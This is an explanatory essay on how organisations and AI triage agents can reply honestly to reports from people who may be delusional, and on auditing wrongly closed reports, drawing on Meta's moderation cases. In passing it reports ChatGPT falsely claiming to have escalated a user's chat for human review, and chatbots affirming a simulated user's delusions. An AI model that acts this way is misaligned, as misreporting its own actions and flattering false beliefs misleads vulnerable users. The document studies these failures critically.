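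*How can I communicate with someone experiencing psychosis?*, from the New South Wales health department, similarly tells staff not to argue with or challenge someone's beliefs, and to inform a supervisor if such a conversation is outside their role. The Mental Health Commission of Canada stresses honesty and warns helpers against making promises they can't keep.

Both the international guide and NSW Health suggest using the person's own words for their experiences, but this needs care in written replies. If a company writes "we are looking into the mind reading", the reader could reasonably take this as an admission. The international guide's phrase "your worries about your safety" is a better model because it refers to the worry without saying whether the danger exists. An agent can similarly write "your worry that the app reads your thoughts".

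The guide rests on expert agreement. In *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (Cottrill, Bond and colleagues, 2021), 32 professionals, 17 people who had experienced psychosis and 10 carers completed three rounds of surveys, rating 515 pieces of advice. The researchers kept the 325 that at least 80% of the professionals, and at least 80% of the other two groups combined, considered important or essential. Nobody tested whether people who received this kind of help did better, and the advice is mainly for conversations in person.

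Clinical research gives some support for not arguing. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* describes an analysis of recorded meetings between five psychiatrists and 14 patients, in which patients often became defensive when a psychiatrist challenged their logic. But avoiding the subject causes problems too. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* cites earlier research in which patients kept trying to talk about their beliefs and psychiatrists kept changing the subject, which made it harder for them to work together. Experts still disagree about the best approach, according to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*.

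A company can look up facts that most friends and relatives can't. The makers of the calendar app can write, "The app shows entries that you type, entries from your email and entries in shared calendars." This tells the woman where an unexpected entry could have come from, and she can check for herself. It also avoids an argument about whether apps read minds.

If she asks whether the app can read her thoughts, the agent should answer "no" once and give the same facts. Refusing to answer would be evasive, and she could take it as a yes. Brooks asked for the truth many times, and a plain answer helped him as soon as he got one. But he still had doubts, and someone with a fixed belief may well reject the same answer.

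### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and giving advice. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and told the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be related to distress. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions and to move sensitive conversations to safer models.

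OpenAI measured the change in three ways. These are its results for difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms:

| Measurement | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of replies in real use that fell short of OpenAI's guides | 65% lower | GPT-5 of August 2025 |
| Clinicians' ratings, from a sample of 677 | 39% fewer undesirable replies | GPT-4o |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 test conversations | 92% acceptable, up from 27% | GPT-5 of August 2025 |

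In the automated test, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with a different old one, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, the automated grader checked replies against the same guides OpenAI had used to teach the model. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of replies.

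OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. It published no equivalent figure for delusions, even though Brooks's delusion developed over about 300 hours of chat.

Experts don't agree on what a good reply is. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear and then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Mental Health First Aid International advises against this kind of direct denial.

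Some researchers, however, count a reply as a failure if it does not correct the belief. Milton describes a 2025 American test in which a user wrote that they were "actually dead" but that people were treating them normally. A reply passed only if it indicated that the user was alive, and GPT-4o did this 45% of the time. In one failed reply, it said that the experience sounded distressing and offered support, much as the first-aid guide recommends.

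What the agent should say may depend on the setting. A chatbot that talks with someone for hours and never disagrees will seem to agree, so it probably has to correct a false belief at some point. A help desk often sends only one or two messages and can use them to report what it found in its records.

Newer comparisons suggest that the choice of model matters. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions and isolated the user, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. Developers replace models every few months, so a ranking like this soon goes out of date. A company also can't learn much from it about how the same model would behave with a help desk's instructions and access to customer records.

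A company can run its own test with, for example, 100 invented messages from people who seem delusional, half of which describe a fault that appears in test records. Two trained reviewers separately judge whether each reply is true, whether it answers the part the agent could check, and whether it endorses or attacks the sender's belief. If the reviewers agree about as often as OpenAI's clinicians did, they will disagree on 23 to 29 of the 100 replies, so a three-point difference between two models would mean very little.

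The test should include follow-up messages in which the user presses the agent to agree. Jared Moore, who studies delusional conversations with chatbots, told Stanford HAI that AI systems tend to defer to users and have no way to slow a spiralling conversation or refer an unstable person for help.

### When a true reassurance feeds a belief

Suppose the agent has sent the calendar report to an engineer and tells the woman, "We have escalated your case to our security team as a high-severity incident." This may be true, but she already believes that someone is reading her thoughts, and the message makes it appear that a security team takes that belief seriously. ChatGPT used almost the same phrase with Brooks when it claimed to have marked his conversation "for human review as a high-severity incident".

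Reassuring her or saying nothing would be no better. "There is nothing to worry about" is a guess until someone has checked, and in her case it would be wrong. Saying nothing would leave her to interpret the silence, as Brooks did.

The agent can avoid most of the problem by describing the check itself: "An engineer is looking at what your calendar displayed on Tuesday and where the entry came from." If the company does this whenever someone reports an unexpected entry, the agent can say so, so that she doesn't feel singled out. It should also tell her when she will hear back, and that she will hear back even if the engineer finds nothing. The reply should leave out severity labels and the names of security teams, though these are useful inside the company.

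Telling a user about a check on her account carries some risk, because a person with a fixed belief may treat any check as confirmation. The agent should still tell her, using accurate language that is as undramatic as possible. If she later learned that staff had secretly examined her account, she would have a real reason to distrust the company.

### A bad reply and a good one

The woman with the calendar app asked the company to stop it reading her thoughts and to tell her who else knew about her hospital appointment. This reply resembles many that companies send:

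| Bad reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We completely understand what you are going through." | Nobody at the company does, and the first-aid guide advises against saying so. |
| "Our app cannot read thoughts, and your data is safe." | The first half argues with her theory and leaves the entry unexplained. The second half is false, because her former husband can see the appointment. |
| "What you saw is expected behaviour." | Like Sam's answer, this turns a possible fault into a policy. |
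| "We have escalated your case as a critical security incident." | It could confirm her fear, and it gives no date for an answer. It also contradicts the two sentences before it. |
| "You may be experiencing psychosis, so please see a doctor." | The agent can't diagnose her from one message. She may stop reading here. |
| "This case is now closed." | It tells her that nobody will read her reply. |

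For the good reply, suppose an engineer has confirmed how the appointment got into the shared calendar. Priya, a colleague with mental health training, has read the woman's message and is free to call. The former husband is called Mark.

| Good reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "It sounds frightening to see that appointment on your screen when you had told nobody about it." | It acknowledges her fear and repeats what she observed, without endorsing her explanation. |
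| "You were right that the app showed it on Tuesday." | The company has checked this, and she may have begun to doubt herself. |
| "The hospital emailed you a confirmation, and your email program copied it into your calendar." | It gives her an ordinary cause that she can verify by finding the email. |
| "Mark can also open that calendar, because you shared it with him two years ago." | She asked who else knew. The sentence says "can open" because the company doesn't know whether he looked. |
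| "If you would like us to remove his access today, reply 'yes'." | It answers her request to make it stop. She decides, since he might notice the change and she may know how he would react. |
| "An engineer is checking whether other customers have the same problem, and I will write to you by 5 p.m. on Friday, whatever the result." | It describes the escalation as a specific check and sets a date. |
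| "You wrote that you haven't slept since Tuesday, and my colleague Priya can call you today if you would like to talk about how you are doing." | It uses her own words, avoids a diagnosis and offers a named person. She can decline. |
| "If you feel unsafe at any time, you can call this crisis line." | It gives her one number, because a long list is hard to use for someone who is struggling to make decisions. |
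| "I am an AI system, and Priya read this message before I sent it." | She knows who wrote to her and that a person was involved. |

The company also has to think about who else might read the reply. If Mark can still open her calendar, he may also have access to her email. It is safer to post the answer inside her account, where she has to sign in again to read it, and to email her only that an answer is waiting. Priya might prefer to give her Mark's name over the phone, so she doesn't learn it alone.

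If the engineer had found nothing, the second, third and fourth sentences would have to change, but the offer of a call would stay the same. The agent could write, "We looked at everything the app displayed on Tuesday and did not find a hospital appointment. If you have a screenshot or remember any of the words, please send them and we will look again." It should not suggest that she imagined the entry, because the records show only what the company's own system displayed.

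### People who write again and again

Some people won't accept even a careful answer, and write back every day. The company should first check whether it has caused this itself. Brooks sent several emails before a person answered him. A Cursor customer told Goldman she had received the same canned answer several times about an error that never went away. An agent that has sent someone the same reply twice should pass the next message to a person.

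Doctors and lawyers have long treated persistent complaining as a possible illness. *From Querulous to Suicidal* traces the idea to 1857, when a German author named Casper described a "claimant's delusion". The delusion began with a legal claim against one opponent and spread to more and more people, and the claimant accused every judge who ruled against them of bias. Such a label is dangerous because each new complaint then looks like another symptom.

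The Ombudsman of New South Wales handles complaints about public bodies. According to *Threat management*, the Ombudsman's guidance says that persistence and a sense of injustice are not enough to call someone querulous. *Threat management* adds that querulous behaviour does not automatically mean a risk of violence. It asks staff to consider in each case whether the person is simply a critical citizen exercising a right to speak.

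People who receive complaints find it difficult to focus on the reported events. In *How physicians make sense of their experience*, doctors who had been through hospital complaints described the complainants by their attitude, emotions and even origins, rather than by what the complainants said had happened.

Persistent complainants are less likely to be right, but some of their complaints are justified. *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients' suicidal thoughts and behaviours* examined disciplinary cases in the Netherlands. Ten people who had each brought at least two cases made up 11% of complainants and filed 29% of complaints. The disciplinary bodies upheld 7 of their 74 complaints, or about 10%, compared with an average of 24%. Ignoring these ten people would have saved a lot of work, but it would also have discarded roughly one in seven of the justified complaints.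 The group is small and the subject unusual, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, most serious reports are worth checking even when the chance of a real problem is far below 10%.

An organisation can therefore limit how often it replies while continuing to read everything. Suppose the man who wrote about agents in the bank's walls sends 40 letters a week after the bank has cancelled his old subscription and refunded him. At ten minutes each, a clerk would need almost seven hours a week to read them. The bank could handle his letters like this:

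1. A named member of staff writes to him, explains what the bank checked and what it found, and says that he will get one reply a week, on Thursdays. The letter also says when the bank will review this limit and how he can object to it.
2. The agent keeps a list of the facts that the bank has already checked, such as the £40 payments on Fridays.
3. It reads every new letter and compares it with the list. A new date, amount, account or witness goes to the clerk, even if the rest of the letter is about the walls.
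4. Any sign of danger to him or someone else goes straight to trained staff, whatever the day and however many similar letters he has sent.
5. Each week the clerk reads one whole letter that the agent did not flag, since the agent may have missed a new fact in an old story.

If the agent flags three letters in a typical week, the clerk reads four and spends 40 minutes on them. The bank should impose the limit because of the number of letters, never because the sender believes in the agents. It should tighten the limit only if his conduct warrants it, for instance if he starts to threaten staff.

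In the tenth week he writes, "Now they come on Mondays as well and take £12." The explanation is the same as before, but the day and the amount are new. The agent sends the letter to the clerk, who finds a £12 payment to a company the man has never dealt with.

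## What content moderation shows about wrongly closed reports

The bank's clerk reads one unflagged letter a week in case the agent has missed something. Social media platforms need a similar check on a far larger scale, because software closes many of their users' reports before anyone reads them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has made some of the mistakes public. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board picks cases that raise important questions, so its cases show how reports get lost but not how often.

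### How a report closes without a reader

Meta's users can flag posts they think break the rules, and they can appeal when Meta removes their own posts. Reviewers can't read every flag and appeal, so software decides which ones they see. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), Meta's classifiers score content on how likely it is to break a rule, how serious the violation would be and how far the post is spreading. Reviewers handle the highest-ranked cases, and software may close the others before anyone reads them.

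This resembles ranking reports by the loss that a review would prevent, using a post's reach to estimate how many people it harms. But reports at the bottom of the list can be closed without a review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and later closed the user's appeal automatically too. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the Oversight Board and it took the case.

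The 48-hour limit had nothing to do with whether the report was right, but in a company's records an expired report can look just like one that somebody read and rejected. An organisation should mark expired reports "closed unread" and keep them out of the examples its agent uses to learn what a bad report looks like.

Public attention also affected how Meta treated these images. Meta had added a similar image of an American public figure to a database of banned images because of media coverage. The image in the Indian case had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked about it.

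Software can also decide both the case and the appeal. In 2023 Meta removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier's score and without human review.

### Six reports about one post

On 8 September 2020, an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme that disputed the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) traces the six reports users made about it.

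Users sent four of the six reports before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020, and two afterwards. Software handled four of the six, either classifying the post as within the rules or closing the report under a policy Meta introduced when the pandemic left it short of reviewers. People reviewed the other two, on 7 October 2020 and 25 May 2023, and left the post up both times. The user who reported it in May 2023 appealed, and software closed the appeal under the same policy. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

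Meta accepts that the second reviewer was wrong, since the ban had by then been in force for two and a half years. It says the post was allowed under the rules of October 2020. The Board disagrees, because those rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes. Even on Meta's account, a person looked at a post that plainly broke a rule and closed the report, so sending a report to a human does not guarantee a correct decision.

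Nobody can say why the reviewer made this mistake, because Meta doesn't require reviewers to record a reason when they leave a post up. Meta also labeled violations only as "hate speech," so it had no figures when the Board asked how well it enforced the rule on Holocaust denial. A company that files every odd report under "not a bug" likewise can't find out how often it wrongly closes claims that an app is spying on someone.

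The Oversight Board was also concerned that an emergency measure from 2020 was still closing appeals in May 2023, after the World Health Organization had declared the emergency over. An organisation that starts closing reports automatically in a busy week should set an end date, as the curl team did when it paused submissions for one month.

The post had fewer than 500 views, so it probably ranked low the whole time. Low reach is at least a rough sign that a post did limited harm, but a complaint about a private leak may never have more than one reader and still describe a disaster for the person who sent it.

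### A cartoon that 210 successful appeals did not save

In January 2022, Meta's software removed a cartoon of three police officers beating a person on the ground, which a Facebook user in Colombia had posted 16 months earlier. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that Meta keeps banks of images it has already judged. Software turns each image into a string of data and compares other posts with it, so a single entry can remove every copy. A reviewer had mistakenly added this cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so a second reviewer apparently missed the mistake.

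Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with the user in 210 of them (98%). But the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post. Meta had still not reviewed the cartoon's entry a month later, when the Board raised the case.

The user who went to the Board had lost their appeal. Meta replaced its original reason for the removal with a different rule, and later admitted that both were wrong. The 210 people who won their appeals got their own posts back, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until this user complained.

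A triage agent can easily acquire something similar. Suppose a clerk closes a report that a calendar app reads minds, and adds "app reads thoughts" to a list of claims that the agent may close at once. The agent then closes every later report that makes this claim, including one from a woman whose former husband can see her hospital appointment. If she appeals and an engineer finds the shared calendar, the company has to fix her account, delete the entry from the list, and find and reopen every report that the agent closed because of it, even though most of the people who sent them will never have appealed.

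Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find the common causes of wrongful removals. The idea is right, but the findings do little good if nobody has to act on them. It would be safer to suspend the rule used to close the reports first and investigate afterwards. For example, the agent could lose permission to use a rule once staff have reversed at least three closures made under it and those reversals make up more than a fifth of the appeals. Because 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, its removals would have met this test after three or four appeals.

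### The journalist who knew people at Meta

The Oversight Board issued its first ruling on a banned account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, in June 2026. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly, so the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. They escalated her complaint, and Meta removed a post that insulted her but left the two threats up. After a second escalation, it found the threats and banned the account.

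The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned about the delay, and noted that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. In the first escalation, a reviewer responded to a complaint and found a violation, so the company could have counted the case as solved even though the review had missed the danger. A reviewer who opens one report about a person should also look at the other reports about that person.

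More than 750 members of the public sent comments that met the Board's terms, most of them about losing their own accounts. Many described appeals that Meta denied within moments. These people chose to write in, and the Board calls their comments anecdotal, but it drew some principles from them. It said companies should let users give written reasons for an appeal and have people review borderline cases. It also said an appeal isn't effective if the company reruns the same automated process on the same inputs.

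People explain themselves when a company gives them the chance. According to the Oversight Board, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024, and eight in ten users chose a new option to add context. One in three said the post was a joke. The figures don't show how often the explanation changed the result.

The June decision was a pilot and contains no formal recommendations. The Oversight Board has since taken another case about a banned account, which it announced on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Two users had reported an Instagram account for hateful conduct. The reviewer found that its profile picture, which showed Romanian fascist leaders, broke a different rule, on dangerous organisations. A triage agent should also be willing to look beyond the category a reporter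 picks, because a frightened customer may well file a privacy leak under "harassment".

### Meta's shift to language models

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta decided in March 2026 to cut back on outside moderators and rely more on AI. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, language models have already replaced about half of human review requests. Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

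Meta reports that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. But some of its staff told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams have shrunk by half (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Financial Times also heard complaints that Meta lacks good measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

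Both accounts could be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse on unusual cases. The improvement is also modest. If people got 10 of every 100 removals wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave almost nine. A model may also repeat the same mistake on every similar post, as the image bank did, whereas a group of reviewers would disagree with one another. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the Board has had confidential access to the new system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry.

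It is unclear how much human review an appeal still gets. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Some users' experiences cast doubt on this. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells the story of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. A person may have made that decision, but could hardly have reviewed much of the account in that time.

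*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar case. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal against the ban after a week and said she could not request another review. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times raised with it, so those cases are little evidence of how accurate the new models are, but they do show the harm a final refusal can do when the first decision is wrong.

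### What Meta's error rates measure

Meta began publishing worldwide figures on wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of all content produced that quarter. Meta reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all content. According to Social Media Today, it also reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

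Meta's moderation mistakes look negligible as a share of all posts but serious as a share of its decisions. Up to one in ten removals on Facebook was wrong, and up to about one in eight on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* puts the totals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. These totals combine mistakes by software and by reviewers (Meta, *False Positive Volume*, 2025), so they can't show which is more accurate.

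All these figures concern posts that Meta took down, so they don't show how often Meta closed a user's report about a post that should have come down. A company that copied these measures for its triage agent would know how often the agent wrongly acted on a report, but not how often it wrongly closed one.

### What Article 20 requires

Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, people have at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. This includes people who reported illegal content and disagree with the outcome. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

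The rule did not yet apply to Meta in May 2023, when software closed the appeal about the Holocaust-denial post. The user had pointed out that the post was illegal in Germany, so a platform whose software closed the same appeal from an EU user today would probably break the rule.

The protection applies only to complaints, so software can still make the first decision alone, and someone who never complains may never reach a person. It also sets no minimum time for the review. A reviewer who approves an AI recommendation every ten seconds formally takes part in the decision, but people under time pressure tend to defer to the machine. The article exempts most small companies, and it doesn't cover a bank's complaints desk or an ordinary help desk.

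The Act also makes platforms publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. These numbers are useful, but it's easy to read too much into them.

### Why appeals reveal so few mistakes

When an agent wrongly closes a report, only the reporter and anyone else the problem affects are likely to notice. If they don't complain, the record looks the same as it would if the agent had been right to close it.

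Suppose an agent closes 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000, 900 came from people who are well and 100 from people who are seriously confused or ill. In the first group 20% appeal, but in the second only 2% do, so the company receives 180 justified appeals from people who are well and two from people who are not. If another 400 people appeal without good reason and staff judge every appeal correctly, the company reverses 182 of 582 appealed decisions, or 31%.

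The 31% greatly overstates the error rate, because people who think they were right are the most likely to appeal. Another 818 people with real problems didn't appeal, so the 182 reversals are far fewer than the wrongly closed reports. In this example, people who are ill sent 10% of the wrongly closed reports but only about 1% of the justified appeals.

That gap can get worse if the company uses appeals to improve its agent. Heise online reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeal cases. A triage agent trained mainly on appeals would learn from people who had the energy and clarity to appeal. Ault, for example, stayed up for about 26 hours trying to get her accounts back. Someone with psychosis may not understand that the company has closed the report, or may take the closure as proof of a plot and never write again.

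A company can make appealing easier by treating any reply to the closing message as an appeal, accepting appeals from relatives, and allowing at least six months, as Article 20 does. The 14 days that the Next.js project allows may be enough for a software developer, but someone who is unwell could be in hospital the whole time. People who have given up won't appeal even if it is very easy, so the company also has to look for its mistakes without waiting for an appeal.

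### Audit samples and their arithmetic

The most direct way to estimate how many reports the agent wrongly closed is an audit sample, in which humans recheck a random selection of closed reports. Random selection makes people who don't complain as likely to be included as people who do.

Suppose reviewers check 300 closures and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower if the rate were higher. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. Across 100,000 closures, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 wrongly closed reports.

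| Closures checked, none wrong | Highest error rate still plausible | False dismissals this allows in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If reviewers find no mistakes, dividing three by the number of closures checked gives roughly the highest plausible error rate. If they find three mistakes in 300 closures, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500.

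An error rate of 1% can also hide a serious failure. If the agent passed on 4,000 reports of real problems and closed another 1,000, it closed a fifth of all such reports. The company should calculate this share too.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every mistake. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate as high as 2%. The Holocaust-denial case makes missed mistakes a realistic worry. Auditors should decide before they see the agent's reasons. They also need access to the account records, or they will find the letter about agents in the bank's walls as implausible as the agent did. In its own accuracy checks, Meta may have two people label a case and a third settle disagreements, according to Meta's *precision metric*.

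The auditors' standards can also shift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A company can detect such shifts by including a few old cases in each audit and checking whether reviewers still reach the same answers. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. AI can make a larger sample affordable, but if the model that closed the reports also audits them, it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

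Audits can miss short failures too. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. A help desk that checks 300 closures a month checks about ten a day. If its error rate rose from 1% to 2% for two days, the 20 reports it checked would probably contain no mistakes. A sudden jump in closures would be a quicker warning.

For each closed report, the auditor checks whether the problem was real and whether the writer needed help. A quarterly review is too late to find out that a writer needed help. If a customer writes that she won't need her account after Sunday, someone should read her message the day she sends it.

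### Checking more of the odd-sounding reports

A purely random sample will contain very few messages from people who seem delusional. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 closed reports sound odd, and the agent wrongly closed 10% of those, or 200 reports. A random sample of 300 would include about six odd-sounding reports and would have a 55% chance of missing all 200 mistakes.

The solution is to sample the odd-sounding reports separately and more heavily. The company doesn't have to guess at anyone's diagnosis for this. It can use the agent's check for messages unlike any it has handled correctly before. The results might look like this:

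| Closed reports | Total | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-sounding | 2,000 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 200 |
| All others | 98,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 980 |

The estimate for the whole inbox is 1,180 mistakes, or about 1.2%. Combining the two samples would give 18 mistakes in 450 reports, or 4%, which is too high because the company deliberately checked a disproportionate share of odd-sounding reports. The separate rates are more useful than the total because they show that the agent is ten times as likely to be wrong when it closes an odd-sounding report. The company should therefore make it harder for the agent to close one.

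### Planting reports with known answers

Audits depend on people spotting mistakes, but a seeded test uses reports whose correct answer the company already knows. Staff create a fault in a test account, write a report about it and put it in the normal queue. Some versions describe the fault plainly, and others blame it on spies or telepathy. If the agent closes 9 of 60 seeded reports, it is missing about 15% of such faults, with a plausible range of 7% to 27%. Staff can also plant wrongly closed reports in the audit sample to measure how many the auditors catch.

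CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, ran a similar test on Meta's platforms. It reported 134 posts that it judged to deny or distort the Holocaust, and Meta removed only 20%. CyberWell decided for itself which posts broke the rules, and some may have been borderline, so this doesn't mean that Meta misses 80% of such posts. But the test did reveal that Meta leaves up some reported posts that break its rules, which its own figures on wrongful removals could not show.

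Seeded reports are a good test only if they are realistic. Invented delusions may be tidier than real ones, and an agent may recognise a test account. The company should warn its duty staff about tests of the emergency procedure, so that nobody sends an ambulance to an address that doesn't exist. Outsiders should not test volunteer projects this way without permission, because maintainers such as curl's have already had too many invented reports.

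### When a closed report should reopen

An audit finds a sample of the mistakes, and the company still has to find the rest. It can do some of this automatically, by having the agent reopen a closed report when any of these things happens:

- The reporter adds a fact, such as a date, an amount or a screenshot.
- Other people describe the same observation, and together the reports pass the threshold for a review.
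- Engineers discover a fault that could have caused what the reporter saw.
- The organisation changes the rule or standard under which it closed the report.
- Staff suspend a closing rule because too many of its decisions were wrong.

Meta's ban on Holocaust denial was a change of this kind. By then, users had reported the meme four times. If Meta had rechecked closed reports about the Holocaust when it changed the rule, it might have removed the meme more than two and a half years earlier.

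The agent should write to people when it reopens their reports, because they may have concluded that they imagined the problem. It should also leave the conversation open to replies. On the public tracker for Claude Code, a bot reportedly locks closed reports after a week, so the user can't add a missing fact.

### What is different about bug reports and complaints

The arithmetic of audit samples applies to any inbox, as does the need to trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. The comparison with content moderation is weaker when it comes to evidence. A moderator can usually see the post, and it will still be available a year later, but the evidence for a complaint is often in a log that the company deletes after a few weeks. An audit at the end of the quarter may come too late to show whether the calendar app displayed the appointment. The agent should save the relevant records when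 it closes a report and keep them until the appeal period ends, with the same limits on access as any other sensitive data.

Many people can also see the same post. Users reported the Holocaust-denial meme six times, and each report was another chance to get the decision right. When £40 leaves one man's account every Friday, nobody else can see it, so if the agent closes his letter, there may never be a second report. This is a reason to audit complaints about a single account more heavily than complaints about something everyone can see.

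In other ways, bug reports and complaints are easier to check than social media posts. An auditor with the ledger can confirm in minutes whether a payment left an account, while even trained reviewers disagree about whether a cartoon praises violence. Companies also receive far fewer reports than Meta does. A small team that checks ten closures a week will have checked 300 after 30 weeks, though it should restart the count if it changes the agent or if the mix of incoming reports shifts, as curl's did within a year.
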